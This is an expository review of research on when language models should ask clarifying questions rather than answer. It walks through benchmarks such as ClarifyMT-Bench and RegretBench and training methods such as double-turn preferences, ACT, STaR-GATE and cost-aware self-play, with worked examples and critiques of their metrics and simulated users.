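The models answered about 22% of the time when a user's vague, off-focus, contradictory or mistaken reply called for another question. Luo and colleagues conclude that models become more likely to answer when they should ask as the conversation gets longer. Their accuracy figures average 77% on the first turn, 54% on the second and 49% on the third.

Those figures probably exaggerate the decline. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 53.4% of first turns and, according to the results by persona, on 71.2% of second decisions. Multiplying the two gives 38.0%, the figure reported for its second turn. For all ten models, the product is within a percentage point of the reported figure, so a dialogue seems to count as correct on later turns only if the earlier decision was correct too. Accuracy would then fall with every turn even if the model got no worse at deciding.

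If the third-turn figures follow the same rule, we can divide out the earlier decisions. For dialogues with the four personas who need more questions, Llama 3.1 8B falls from 84% on the second decision to about 49% on the third, and Qwen2.5-72B falls from 74% to about 64%. Llama 3.1 70B falls slightly, while the other seven models do at least as well on the third decision as on the second. Under-asking is common in later turns, but this evidence suggests that only some models do it more as the conversation goes on.

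Better evidence of early stopping comes from puzzles with a known number of missing facts. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, use the rules of each problem to compute what a model needs to know. In one of their examples, an animal that can swim might be a shark, dolphin, penguin or turtle. Learning that it has gills identifies it as a shark, but identifying a penguin takes three facts. Models almost always noticed that something was missing but misjudged how much. When a logic problem lacked two facts, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. The more facts a problem lacked, the more strongly a model's success correlated with how long it kept asking.

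An early answer may also make a model's later answers worse. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that every model performed better in conversations where it made its first attempt at an answer later. The proposed explanation is that premature answers contain wrong assumptions, which then conflict with what the user says next. The finding is a correlation, and some conversations may have been easier than others.

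### Regret

Benchmarks that mark each decision right or wrong treat all mistakes as equally bad. They also use prewritten dialogues, so the questions a model would ask don't affect the rest of the conversation. Ta and colleagues' RegretBench instead lets the model hold its own conversation and scores the result.

Each item has an ambiguous request and a hidden list of possible intents. The program picks one intent at random, with equal probability, and a simulated user answers the model's questions accordingly. The model can ask up to five questions in its own words. Another part of the program checks whether each question concerns something that distinguishes the intents, such as the city or the year. The reward for one conversation is

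$$R = U - C - P$$

where $U$ is 1 if the model ends up with the right intent and 0 otherwise. $C$ is the question cost, which the benchmark calculates from the amount of text the model writes. $P$ adds up penalties for questions that don't help to separate the intents, for asking after the intent is already clear, and for failing to commit to an answer. The model also loses points when the user's reply is uncertain, off-topic or contradictory.

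Averaging $R$ over the possible intents gives the value of a clarification policy $\pi$. Regret is how far that value falls short of a reference policy:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi)=R(\pi_{\text{ref}})-R(\pi)$$

The reference is a planning program that works directly with the benchmark's list of intents and useful questions. It is a strong policy for this game, and nobody has shown that it is the best possible policy in ordinary language. Since clarification can gain more on some requests than on others, Ta and colleagues also divide regret by the reference policy's advantage over the best immediate guess:

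$$\text{Normalised regret}=\frac{R(\pi_{\text{ref}})-R(\pi)}{R(\pi_{\text{ref}})-R(\pi_{\text{guess}})}$$

A value of 0 means the model did as well as the reference policy, and 1 means it did as well as guessing immediately. A value above 1 means the model would have done better to guess.

Suppose a user asks the paper's example question, "Where is the City-County Building?", and four cities have one, all equally likely. The paper doesn't give the weights it uses, so these numbers are invented. The penalties are 0.03 for writing a question, 0.05 for writing the answer, and a further 0.05 if the question was needless. The reference policy scores 0.99 and the best immediate guess scores 0.25.

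| What the model does | Right intent | Text cost | Penalty | Reward | Regret | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which city, then answers | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Asks which city, asks the user to confirm it, then answers | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Guesses at once | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 1.07 |
| Asks which city, but writes pages of text | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 1.49 | 2.01 |

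Three of the four policies always find the right building, yet their rewards range from 0.92 to −0.50.

### How the models scored

The next table gives results for ten of the sixteen model settings that Ta and colleagues tested on factual questions with a cooperative user.

| Model | Right intent | Questions asked | Text cost | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.140 | 0.659 | 0.56 |
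| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.113 | 0.658 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning off | 75.4% | 1.16 | 0.103 | 0.624 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 79.6% | 1.15 | 0.131 | 0.595 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, reasoning on | 71.1% | 1.07 | 0.114 | 0.566 | 0.75 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.5% | 1.63 | 0.139 | 0.565 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 77.4% | 1.18 | 0.184 | 0.550 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 71.7% | 1.45 | 0.157 | 0.484 | 0.89 |
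| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.219 | 0.439 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | 4.584 | −4.236 | 8.75 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 tied, although GPT-4.1 is an older model that doesn't write out its reasoning. Turning reasoning off helped DeepSeek V4 Flash slightly and hurt Qwen 3.5 Flash, so reasoning has no consistent effect on this test.

Llama 4 Scout found the right intent about as often as GPT-4.1 and would have ranked above it on accuracy alone, but its reward was a third lower. Scout asked almost one more question per conversation, and about half of the reward gap comes from the additional text and half from penalties. Its normalised regret of 0.97 means that it did barely better by asking questions than it would have by guessing immediately.

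Even the best models are far from zero regret, and they could never reach it because they lose more reward for their text than the reference policy does. The reference policy's score, which is the sum of a model's reward and regret, is above 0.99 for nearly every model in the test. This planner therefore almost always finds the intent and loses almost nothing for text, while the most concise model in the table loses 0.10. Of Gemini 3.1 Pro's regret of 0.34, 0.16 comes from wrong intents, 0.14 from its text and 0.04 from penalties.

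Adding either an example of a good clarifying dialogue or brief guidance on when to ask and when to answer to the prompt brought small gains. The guidance raised Qwen 3.5 Flash's reward from 0.566 to 0.586 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.565 to 0.575. The example helped less, and it made Qwen ask fewer questions and miss the user's intent slightly more often.

Shopping requests were much harder. The best of three models, Llama 4 Maverick, had a normalised regret of 0.99, so it did no better than recommending a product straight away. Grok 4.1 Fast asked 2.9 questions per conversation and had a regret of 2.01.

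### Same asking rate, different policy

Neither benchmark ranks models by how often they ask, because models that ask equally often can score very differently. Suppose a guess is right 50% of the time on half of the queries and 95% of the time on the other half. With the first section's numbers, a perfect question leaves 80 points. A model that asks only about the hard half averages 87.5 points, while one that asks only about the easy half averages 65, which is less than the 72.5 it would get by never asking.

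*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) tested models on questions about companies' financial tables, 16% of which were ambiguous. When a prompt let Qwen2.5-7B choose between asking and answering, it asked for clarification on about 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. After the same model was trained to ask selectively, it did so on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. Its overall asking rate changed little, from about 40% to 36%, but the score for its final answers rose from 0.48 to 0.80. Some of that gain came from better answering, since a version trained on example conversations scored 0.58 without asking anything. About 60% of the selective model's clarifying questions were still in response to clear requests, because those were much more common.

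The overall rate of asking is similarly misleading in Luo and colleagues' results. GPT-4.1 asked on about 69% of second turns, close to the ideal two thirds, but still made the wrong choice 28% of the time. The overall rate hid these errors because the model asked about as many needless questions as it gave premature answers.

One remedy is to report the asking rate for ambiguous and clear requests separately, as Li and colleagues do. Another is to allow every system the same number of questions and see where it asks them. When Zhang and Choi allowed questions on only 10% of inputs, their method for choosing those inputs improved performance twice as much as choosing at random.

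### Costs, labels and users

Changing the penalty for asking questions can change which model scores higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 tie under Ta and colleagues' weights. If the penalty for text were halved, Gemini would lead 0.73 to 0.72 because it finds the right intent more often. If it were doubled, GPT-4.1 would lead 0.55 to 0.52. The designers chose the weight without input from users.

The benchmark also penalizes the amount of text the model writes rather than the effort it demands of the user. K2-Think V2 asked about twice as many questions as Llama 4 Scout but received about twenty times the penalty, so its very poor score mostly reflects how much it wrote. If much of that text was reasoning that a user would never read, the score is a poor measure of how annoying the conversation was.

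Ta and colleagues' benchmark scores every wrong answer as zero, whether the user asked about a film or a law. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) predicts that uncertainty affects people's decision to ask most when a wrong action would have serious consequences. A benchmark that treats all wrong answers as equally serious can't test whether models do the same, and Ta and colleagues acknowledge that high-stakes uses may justify extra confirmation. *ClarifyMT-Bench* doesn't weight errors by their consequences either, so a needless question to a busy user counts the same as a wrong guess.

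The results also depend on which requests are labeled as needing a question. Luo and colleagues give this label to "Tell me about quantum computing", but many people would be happy with an overview. The models asked only 54% of the time on requests with an unclear scope like this one, compared with 96% on those with an unclear goal, like "Help me write a report", so some of their apparent failures to ask may have been good judgment. Some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's further questions may also have been reasonable, because a request can still lack other details after a precise reply supplies the one the assistant asked for. Two annotators checked a sample of the requests and agreed moderately well on which to keep, but this didn't test whether people would agree on when to ask.

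RegretBench avoids judging each turn, but it depends on a list of intents drawn from existing datasets, so a sensible question about something outside the list can count as unhelpful. Huang and colleagues' puzzles have the most reliable labels, because logic determines whether the model has enough information. Few everyday requests can be checked this way, and *When and What to Ask* (2026) instead gives each request a checklist of points the model should cover.

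Finally, the scores depend on how the simulated users behave. *ClarifyMT-Bench* divides its users equally among six personas, one of which refuses to elaborate. If half of all users replied precisely and the other five personas made up 10% each, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the second decision would drop from 74.8% to 59.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B's would rise from 57.9% to 73.4%. Claude, which ranked second among the ten models, would then score well below Qwen2.5-7B, which ranked last.

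In RegretBench, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick tie when the user is cooperative. When the user sometimes contradicts themselves, Qwen's reward falls to 0.40 and Llama's only to 0.49. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with 451 real people and found that simulated users can be too easy. They can also be too unhelpful. The simulated user in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) replied "I don't know" to about 5% of questions, and the researchers suspect that real users would help much more.

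## Preference training on simulated replies

Models often answer ambiguous queries that they can recognise as ambiguous. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (ICLR 2025), Zhang, Knox and Choi speculate that one reason is the way developers collect labels for preference training. Annotators usually rank possible replies without seeing how the conversation would continue, so they may prefer a complete answer to a clarifying question, even when the answer assumes the wrong reading of the query. A model trained on many such labels would therefore learn not to ask clarifying questions.

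### Evidence for the suspected cause

Most of the evidence comes from Shaikh and colleagues, who trained Mistral 7B, an openly available model, in the two usual stages and tested it at ten points in each. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate example conversations. In the second, it underwent preference training on UltraFeedback, a public set of ranked replies. At each test point, the model wrote messages as an emotional supporter, and the researchers checked whether it asked for clarification, followed up or acknowledged in the same places as the human supporter had. The imitation stage had no detectable effect on this agreement. Agreement fell during preference training, and for clarification its correlation with the amount of training was −0.78. The preferred replies in UltraFeedback are also less likely to contain a question than the rejected ones (13.8% compared with 18.4%).

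This evidence is weaker than it looks. The rankings in UltraFeedback are synthetic, so we can learn little about human annotators from the percentages, which also count all questions rather than only clarifying ones. Clarifying requests were too rare to measure well. They made up 0.5% of a Mistral model's messages before preference training and 0.9% after it, with margins of error about as large as the figures. Shaikh and colleagues found similar declines in Llama 7B models trained on human rankings, with agreement falling by 39% or 42.5% depending on the training algorithm. But those averages combine clarification with follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see".

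There is fair evidence that preference training makes models less inclined to check what someone means, but it is still a conjecture that this happens because annotators see only one reply. Annotators might reject questions because the questions are poor, or because people dislike being asked, and in that case showing them the rest of the conversation would change little. A direct test would have people rank the same candidate replies twice, with and without the turns that follow, but neither team ran one. Kuhn and colleagues' rival explanation, that training data contain few clarifying questions, has not been ruled out either. The assistant asks a question of any kind in only 11.8% of the conversations that Mistral was trained to imitate.

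### Labels that wait for the user's reply

The proposed fix could work even if the explanation of the problem is wrong. In Zhang, Knox and Choi's procedure, annotators reply to each clarifying question and rank the options only after reading the model's final answer. The resulting labels are called double-turn preferences. The procedure would suit human annotators, but the researchers ran it with simulated users.

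They started from three models without chat training: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. Each model first learned to write clarifying questions by imitating 8,000 examples from GPT-4, which was given several possible answers to a query and wrote a question to tell them apart. The possible answers came from AmbigQA's annotators for half of the examples and from Llama 2's conflicting guesses for the other half. The guesses proved at least as useful as the human annotations. Llama 2's final score was 2.4 points higher when it trained on the guesses alone than on the annotations alone, and using both added another 4.5 points.

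The labelling then starts with a query for which the model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer. The dataset lists the answers that annotators considered correct, and the program creates one simulated user for each distinct answer. Every simulated user replies to every question in line with the answer they expect, and a separate answering model reads each exchange and responds. Suppose there are $k$ users, user $i$ expects the answer $y_i$, and $\hat y_i(q)$ is what that user receives after question $q$. The question's score is

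$$\text{score}(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_i(q)=y_i\right]$$

which is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. The direct answer's score is the share of users who expected that answer. When a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer ranks higher, so that the model doesn't learn to ask needlessly.

The paper's example query is "Who is the highest paid football player?" GPT-4 took it to be about soccer, and Gemini took it to be about American football. The table scores four invented options for a hypothetical third user who means women's soccer.

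| Option | Men's soccer | American football | Women's soccer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with the best-paid man in soccer | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1/3 |
| Ask "This year, or over a whole career?" | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1/3 |
| Ask "Soccer or American football?" | Right | Right | Wrong | 2/3 |
| Ask which sport, and whether men's or women's | Right | Right | Right | 3/3 |

All three users reply "this year" to the question about careers, so the model gains no useful information and gives them all the same answer as before. That question ties with the direct answer and loses the tiebreak. The question about the sport beats the direct answer, and the fullest question beats everything else. The four options yield six training pairs. An annotator who saw only the four messages might well have ranked the direct answer first.

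The pairs go into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common algorithm for preference training. Let $w$ be the better reply in a pair and $l$ the worse one. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model currently gives to a reply and $\pi_0$ the probability it gave before this stage. The algorithm computes

$$\Delta=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_0(w)}-\log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_0(l)}\right]$$

and minimises $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. The loss falls as the better reply becomes more likely than it used to be and the worse one less likely. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round have the most influence.

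These labels put almost no penalty on asking, because a question wins if it satisfies just one more simulated user than the direct answer does. They also count every reading equally. If 90% of real users mean men's soccer, the direct answer scores 90 points on the first section's scale and the fullest question scores 80, but the label still favours the question. Zhang, Knox and Choi trained on about 64,600 queries from the Google search data behind AmbigQA, and only about one in ten had more than one distinct answer. The others each had a single simulated user, so a question could beat the direct answer only when the direct answer was wrong and the exchange corrected it.

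### Better questions, but little skill in timing them

The test used 1,960 AmbigQA questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 answers each. The score is F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of expected answers it found. If the model asks a clarifying question, an answer counts only if the model gives it to the user who wanted it.

| What the model does | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
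|---|---|---|---|
| Gives one answer | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Gives several answers | 21.4 | 24.7 | 21.4 |
| Always asks, after imitation only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, trained on single-reply preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses, trained on double-turn preferences | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Double-turn preferences beat single-reply ones by 4.4 to 5.6 points, which Zhang, Knox and Choi summarise as a gain of 4–5%. The single-reply labels came from a reward model, a program trained on 3.8 million ordinary preferences to score replies, and it only ranked clarifying questions against each other. The result therefore shows that single-reply labels are bad at picking out the useful question, but it doesn't test the paper's hypothesis that annotators favour answers over questions.

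Giving several answers did no better than a single guess here, even though the program specified how many answers the model should give. These small models often lacked the facts needed to answer the other readings of a question, so the extra answers were mostly wrong. The best results also relied on two separate models, one to ask and one to answer, and merging them lowered performance by between 1.9 and 4.1 points.

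These gains are for models that ask about every query. Versions that could choose whether to ask did so for 56–61% of queries and scored 7 to 9 points lower than those that always asked. On Llama 2 and Gemma, they also gained less than half as much per question asked, relative to answering directly, as the models that always asked. Asking less often therefore can't explain the whole drop, and either their questions or their answers were also worse.

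Zhang, Knox and Choi also report a 3% gain in deciding when to ask. They count a decision as right if the model answers the clear queries it would get right and asks about the rest. Llama 2 decided correctly 61.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for prompting a chat model to reason about ambiguity, 57.7% for a separately trained detector, and 55.4% for asking equally often at random. Against human labels of ambiguity, Llama 2 scored 53.7%, hardly better than random choice and worse than the detector's 59.0%. It had learned something about when its own answer would be wrong, but almost nothing about which queries people find ambiguous. Across the three models, choosing which queries to ask about raised F1 by only 0.6 to 1.0 points over picking them at random.

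### Users who already know the answer

A simulated user can inflate results like these by giving the answer away. In the test, GPT-4 plays the user and sees the expected answer so that it can reply consistently, but its instructions forbid it to state that answer. The program also discards any reply that contains the answer and counts that user as unsatisfied. A different simulator plays the user during training, partly so that the model can't adapt to the one used in the test.

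The filter catches only literal leaks. On the 788 queries labeled clear, the models that always asked still scored 12 to 15 points higher than the ones that answered directly, which is at least roughly the gain on ambiguous queries. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions help a model recover correct answers in general. Another possible explanation is that the simulated user knows the answer and picks a reply that hints at it. In one training example, someone asks whether the Red Army or the White Army won, and the model asks whether they mean the Russian Civil War or a specific battle. A simulated user who expects "the White Army" says "specific battle", and the model can learn to associate that reply with that answer. A real person asking who won doesn't know which reply leads to the correct answer. Some of the queries labeled clear may actually be ambiguous, so it is hard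 to say how much of the gain comes from hints.

Pranav M R and colleagues later checked for a related problem in their own simulator, which was instructed to reveal one missing detail at a time. A judge model read 667 of its answers to each of two trained assistants. It found two or more hidden details in 31% of the answers to the assistant trained with a patient user, and in 20% of the answers to the one trained with an impatient user. The simulator rarely volunteered a detail it hadn't been asked about. It revealed most of the details in response to questions about their general topic, so an assistant could still gain by asking broad questions.

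### Pairs that contrast asking with answering

The double-turn method needs a list of every answer that users might expect. *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses example conversations instead. Its method, action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), treats "ask" and "answer" as two actions. Each training pair contains a better reply that takes one action and a worse reply that takes the other.

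A user might ask a financial assistant for the recorded investment for the Americas when the company's table has two such figures, 3,419 for leases and 6,726 for loans. In the example conversation, the assistant asks which one the user means, so that question becomes the preferred reply. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, is then told to take the opposite action and writes the rejected reply, which might state 3,419. In examples where the assistant answered directly, Gemini writes an unnecessary question as the rejected reply.

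Training starts with these pairs and revises them at each step. The model being trained writes its own reply to the same message, and a prompted language model classifies the reply as asking or answering. If the action is wrong, the reply replaces the rejected one in the pair. If the action is right, the conversation continues with a simulated user until the model gives a final answer. If the outcome is correct, the whole continuation becomes the new preferred reply. Otherwise, it becomes the new rejected reply. The program then applies the DPO update.

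Replacing Gemini's text with the model's own matters because Gemini may have written a reply that the smaller model would never produce, and making that reply less likely teaches the model little. Continuing the conversation matters because a well-timed question can still be useless. Chen and colleagues removed each part in turn, using 50 training conversations from PACIFIC, the dataset of questions about companies' financial reports that Li and colleagues later used. Without the model's own replies, the score for choosing between asking and answering fell from 82.2 to 74.8. Without the simulated continuation, that score fell only to 81.4, but the score for the quality of answers after a clarifying question fell from 57.2 to 50.1. The continuation therefore mainly taught the model to ask useful questions and use the replies, rather than when to ask.

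The main experiments fine-tuned Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on Mistral, on 50, 100 or 250 conversations. The table compares the results on PACIFIC with those of plain imitation, which trains on the same conversations without rejected replies. All three scores run from 0 to 100. The first score gives equal weight to asking and answering, although clarifying questions are much rarer in the data.

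| Conversations | Method | Choosing to ask or answer | Final answers | Final answers after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Imitation | 69.0 | 61.3 | 43.5 |
| 50 | ACT | 82.2 | 61.9 | 57.2 |
| 100 | Imitation | 82.3 | 60.3 | 49.9 |
| 100 | ACT | 86.0 | 62.0 | 57.4 |
| 250 | Imitation | 86.9 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| 250 | ACT | 89.6 | 65.7 | 62.0 |

ACT's advantage in choosing when to ask is large with 50 conversations and small with 250. Its advantage in final answers overall never exceeds 2.4 points. Chen and colleagues highlight a 35.7% relative improvement in this measure, but they are comparing ACT with a fine-tuned Gemini Pro that did unusually badly, rather than with the same Zephyr model after imitation training. ACT most clearly improves the answers that follow a clarifying question, but these are a minority because most PACIFIC questions are clear.

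In a second task, the researchers made database requests ambiguous and tested whether the model's final query returned the right result. After ACT on 250 conversations, Zephyr chose correctly between asking and answering 99.9% of the time, but only 52.3% of its queries were right. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with ten example conversations in its prompt, chose correctly only 72.1% of the time but got 63.5% of its queries right. Skill at writing queries mattered more here than skill at spotting ambiguity. ACT helped most when data were scarce, nearly doubling the share of right queries from 21.9% to 43.6% with 50 conversations. Imitation on all 14,000 available conversations reached 63.1%, so ACT is mainly useful to developers who can't collect that many.

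The third task, questions about short passages, shows how far ACT depends on its examples. Annotators of that dataset often disagreed about which questions were ambiguous. Their agreement score was 0.26, compared with 0.62 for PACIFIC, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 100 or 250 conversations, ACT was no better than imitation at deciding when to ask, though its final answers were closer to the expected ones. Chen and colleagues also showed that ACT hardly needs action labels, because Gemini could add them with 98.5% agreement. But Gemini only marked whether the assistant in the example had asked, so ACT still relied on the judgment of whoever wrote the conversation about whether it should have.

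One of their side experiments bears on the hypothesis about annotators. Zephyr had already gone through preference training on UltraFeedback, the set in which preferred replies contain fewer questions. After imitating 50 PACIFIC conversations, it scored 69.0 on choosing when to ask, while the Mistral model it was built on, without any chat training, scored 57.7. With ACT, the scores were 82.2 and 75.7. Zephyr had also imitated ordinary chat conversations, so the difference can't be attributed to preference training alone. Training on single-reply preferences may have changed Zephyr's default behaviour, but it didn't stop the model from learning to ask.

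### Questions that make an ideal answer more likely

Both methods followed an idea that Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, had applied to open-ended requests, such as asking for a recipe, where there is no single correct answer. They gave each simulated user a detailed persona. GPT-4 read the persona and wrote an ideal response $g$ to the request $t$. Mistral 7B, which couldn't see the persona, held ten conversations $s$ with the user, each with up to three questions. The program kept the conversation with the highest

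$$\log p_{0}(g\mid t,s)$$

where $p_0$ is the probability that the original Mistral gives to the ideal response after reading the conversation. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on the conversations they had kept and repeated the process with the improved model. Combining 500 training requests and 50 test requests with different personas gave 25,500 cases.

After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on 72% of test cases. When other language models played the user, the figure fell to 65% and 62%, the latter after one round. Much of the improvement must have come from learning to use the replies, not just from asking better questions. When the original model wrote the response from the trained model's conversations, it won at most 57% of the time, and after a third round the advantage disappeared.

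The training had to include responses as well as questions, because a version trained on questions alone lost the ability to respond and kept asking. Training on GPT-4's ideal responses also failed. GPT-4 had been given the whole persona, so its responses mentioned preferences that had never come up in the conversation, and the model learned to invent such details. Andukuri and colleagues solved both problems by having the model write its own response to each selected conversation and training it on those responses.

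### What counts as a worthwhile question

The three methods use different tests for whether a question was worth asking. Suppose the model's direct answer would suit every user, and a clarifying question would lead to an equally good result one turn later. Double-turn labels reject the question because it only ties with the direct answer. ACT accepts it if the assistant in the example conversation asked at that point, regardless of what a direct answer would have achieved. STaR-GATE may keep it, because it compares the conversation only with nine others that also contain questions. STaR-GATE also sets the length of each conversation at random, so the model doesn't learn when to stop.

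Only the double-turn method compares asking with not asking, which is the comparison needed to measure the value of information, but it needs an answer key that covers the plausible readings. ACT can learn from a person's judgment about when a question is appropriate, including considerations that no answer key records, but it also learns that person's mistakes. STaR-GATE works where nobody can list the right answers, but a rise in the probability of one ideal text is weak evidence that a question helped. Andukuri and colleagues found that this probability rose over the rounds even when the replies came from the wrong persona, though it stayed much lower than with the right one. Part of the score therefore comes from information that would suit almost anyone.

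Zhang, Knox and Choi compared two of these standards by ranking the same clarifying questions with each. Ranking by the number of users who got the right answer beat ranking by the summed probabilities of the right answers on all three models, by 5.6 points on Llama 2, 2.4 on Gemma and 0.6 on Llama 3. So for factual queries, it is better to check the answer the model actually gives.

### Later methods

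All of these experiments used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, far weaker than current ones, and the scores say little about how often a 2026 assistant would ask. The training ideas have lasted better. Li and colleagues combined two of them in 2026. Like STaR-GATE, their method measures how much more likely the right answer becomes, but it scores each question separately, by comparing the probability with and without the user's reply:

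$$\text{gain}=\log p_0(\text{right answer}\mid\text{with reply})-\log p_0(\text{right answer}\mid\text{without reply})$$

This gives credit to the particular question that helped, whereas STaR-GATE keeps or discards whole conversations. The method also adds a bonus of 0.3 for asking about a query that annotators labelled ambiguous, and subtracts 0.3 for answering such a query directly or asking about a clear one. Removing the bonus cut the rate of asking about ambiguous questions from 87% to 17%, so the information score alone didn't teach the model when to ask. A frozen copy of the model does the scoring, as in STaR-GATE. When the model in training scored its own questions, the score for answers after a clarifying question dropped from 0.77 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

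On PACIFIC, Li and colleagues report an overall score of 0.795 for their own model and quote 0.681 for ACT. The gap isn't a fair measure of progress because their model started from Qwen2.5-7B and could draw on about 15,000 training questions, while ACT started from Zephyr and used at most 250 conversations. The 0.681 is also ACT's score for immediate replies. It scored 0.657 on complete conversations.

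In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey returned to plain imitation on PACIFIC with two newer small models. Before training, both models almost never asked about ambiguous questions. Afterward, they asked about most of them and lost only one or two points of accuracy on clear ones, but their answers after asking were still mostly wrong. Imitation doesn't always teach a model when to ask. The fine-tuned model that Li and colleagues used as the starting point for reinforcement learning never asked. When imitation does teach this, the harder problem is asking for the right detail and then using it, which ACT's simulated continuations address.

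These three methods are now standard references, though *Let Me Clarify* (2026) still describes clarifying behaviour as rare in practice. None of them can adapt to how much each user minds questions, because they apply no penalty for asking, apart from the tie-break in double-turn labels. Chen later worked with Berant and colleagues on a model that takes a stated penalty for asking as an input when deciding whether to ask.

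## Training a model to respond to the price of a question

Berant and colleagues, a team mostly from Google, give their model each query along with the price of a clarifying question and the price of each word in its final reply. The model learns to choose the action that has the highest payoff at those prices. The approach builds on collaborative self-play, which *Don't lie to your friends* (Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues, 2025) used to teach models when to answer from memory, use a tool or hedge.

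### Three actions and two prices

The assistant can answer directly, give a multi-answer, or ask a clarifying question. If it asks, a simulated user who knows the intended reading replies, and the assistant then gives an answer or a multi-answer. The simulated user picks out whatever fits its reading and returns that as the final answer. The reward for the whole conversation is

$$R=\text{accuracy}-\alpha\cdot(\text{questions asked})-\beta\cdot(\text{words in the final reply})$$

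where accuracy runs from 0 to 100, $\alpha$ is the price of a question and $\beta$ is the price of a word.

Accuracy here is a loose measure, an F1 score for word overlap between the final answer and the correct one. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks when Frontier took over Verizon in California. The trained model asks a sensible question and then answers April 1, 2017. The correct answer is April 1, 2016, but the model still scores about 67 points because two of the three words match.

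The best action depends on the prices. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter book came out, and is equally likely to mean the UK release in 1997 or the US release in 1998. A direct answer takes one word, and a sentence that gives both dates takes about 15.

| Price of a question | Price of a word | Guess | Ask, then answer | Give both dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 49.9 | 99.9 | 98.5 |
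| 20 | 0.1 | 49.9 | 79.9 | 98.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 45 | 75 | 25 |

Asking scores highest when questions carry no penalty, giving both dates scores highest when only questions are heavily penalized, and asking scores highest again when words are heavily penalized too. Guessing does best only when one reading is much more likely than the others. If 90% of users meant the UK edition, for example, a guess would score 85 in the last row, more than either alternative.

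### Picking the best action on average

The model is trained to imitate its own best conversations, as in STaR-GATE. The assistant starts as Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and a fixed copy of the same model plays the user. Replacing this user with a different Gemma model gave similar results. For each conversation, the program draws a price of 0, 2 or 20 per question and 0.1, 0.7 or 5 per word. The assistant sees the prices but not the intended reading.

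The assistant can ask at most one question, which leaves four possible action sequences: an answer or a multi-answer, each with or without a question first. For a query $q$ and a pair of prices, the program picks the sequence with the highest average reward,

$$s^*=\arg\max_s \sum_i p_i\,\bar R(s\mid q,i,\alpha,\beta)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of reading $i$ and $\bar R$ is the mean reward of the rollouts that followed sequence $s$ when the user had that reading in mind. For each reading, it then takes the highest-scoring rollout that followed $s^*$ and fine-tunes the assistant on its turns in that conversation. The whole procedure runs three times, each time with the improved assistant.

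The program has to judge each choice across all the readings the user might have in mind, because the assistant can't know which one is right when it chooses. Imitating the rollout with the highest reward would be simpler, but it would reward luck. In the Louisville query, suppose the men's and women's teams are equally likely, each question has a price of 20, and words have none. A guess earns 100 if it matches the user's team and 0 if it doesn't, while asking always earns 80. The rollout with the highest reward is always a lucky guess, so the model would learn to guess, although guessing earns only 50 on average.

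Berant and colleagues tested the averaging step by removing it for one round of training. The reward fell from 2.0 to −11.5 on ambiguous AmbigQA queries, but only from 45.8 to 44.8 on ambiguous PACIFIC queries. Averaging helps, but on AmbigQA it probably didn't do so by preventing guessing. The version without averaging was slightly more accurate there and lost about 15 points more to penalties. The penalty for a question averaged 7.3 points over the three prices, so at least half of that loss must have come from longer replies.

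The program also discards rollouts with very low accuracy, which removed 66% of rollouts on AmbigQA in the first round and 25% on PACIFIC. The published algorithm lists this step before the averaging. If failed guesses are in fact removed at that point, the averages make guessing look safer than it is.

### What a question was worth

Before training, Gemma answered every query directly in one run and asked a question about every query in another. The difference in F1 between the two runs shows the highest price at which asking about every query is worthwhile, ignoring reply length.

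| Queries | F1, always answering | F1, always asking | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, ambiguous | 14.33 | 16.30 | 1.97 |
| AmbigQA, clear | 35.58 | 31.86 | −3.72 |
| PACIFIC, ambiguous | 52.25 | 62.70 | 10.45 |
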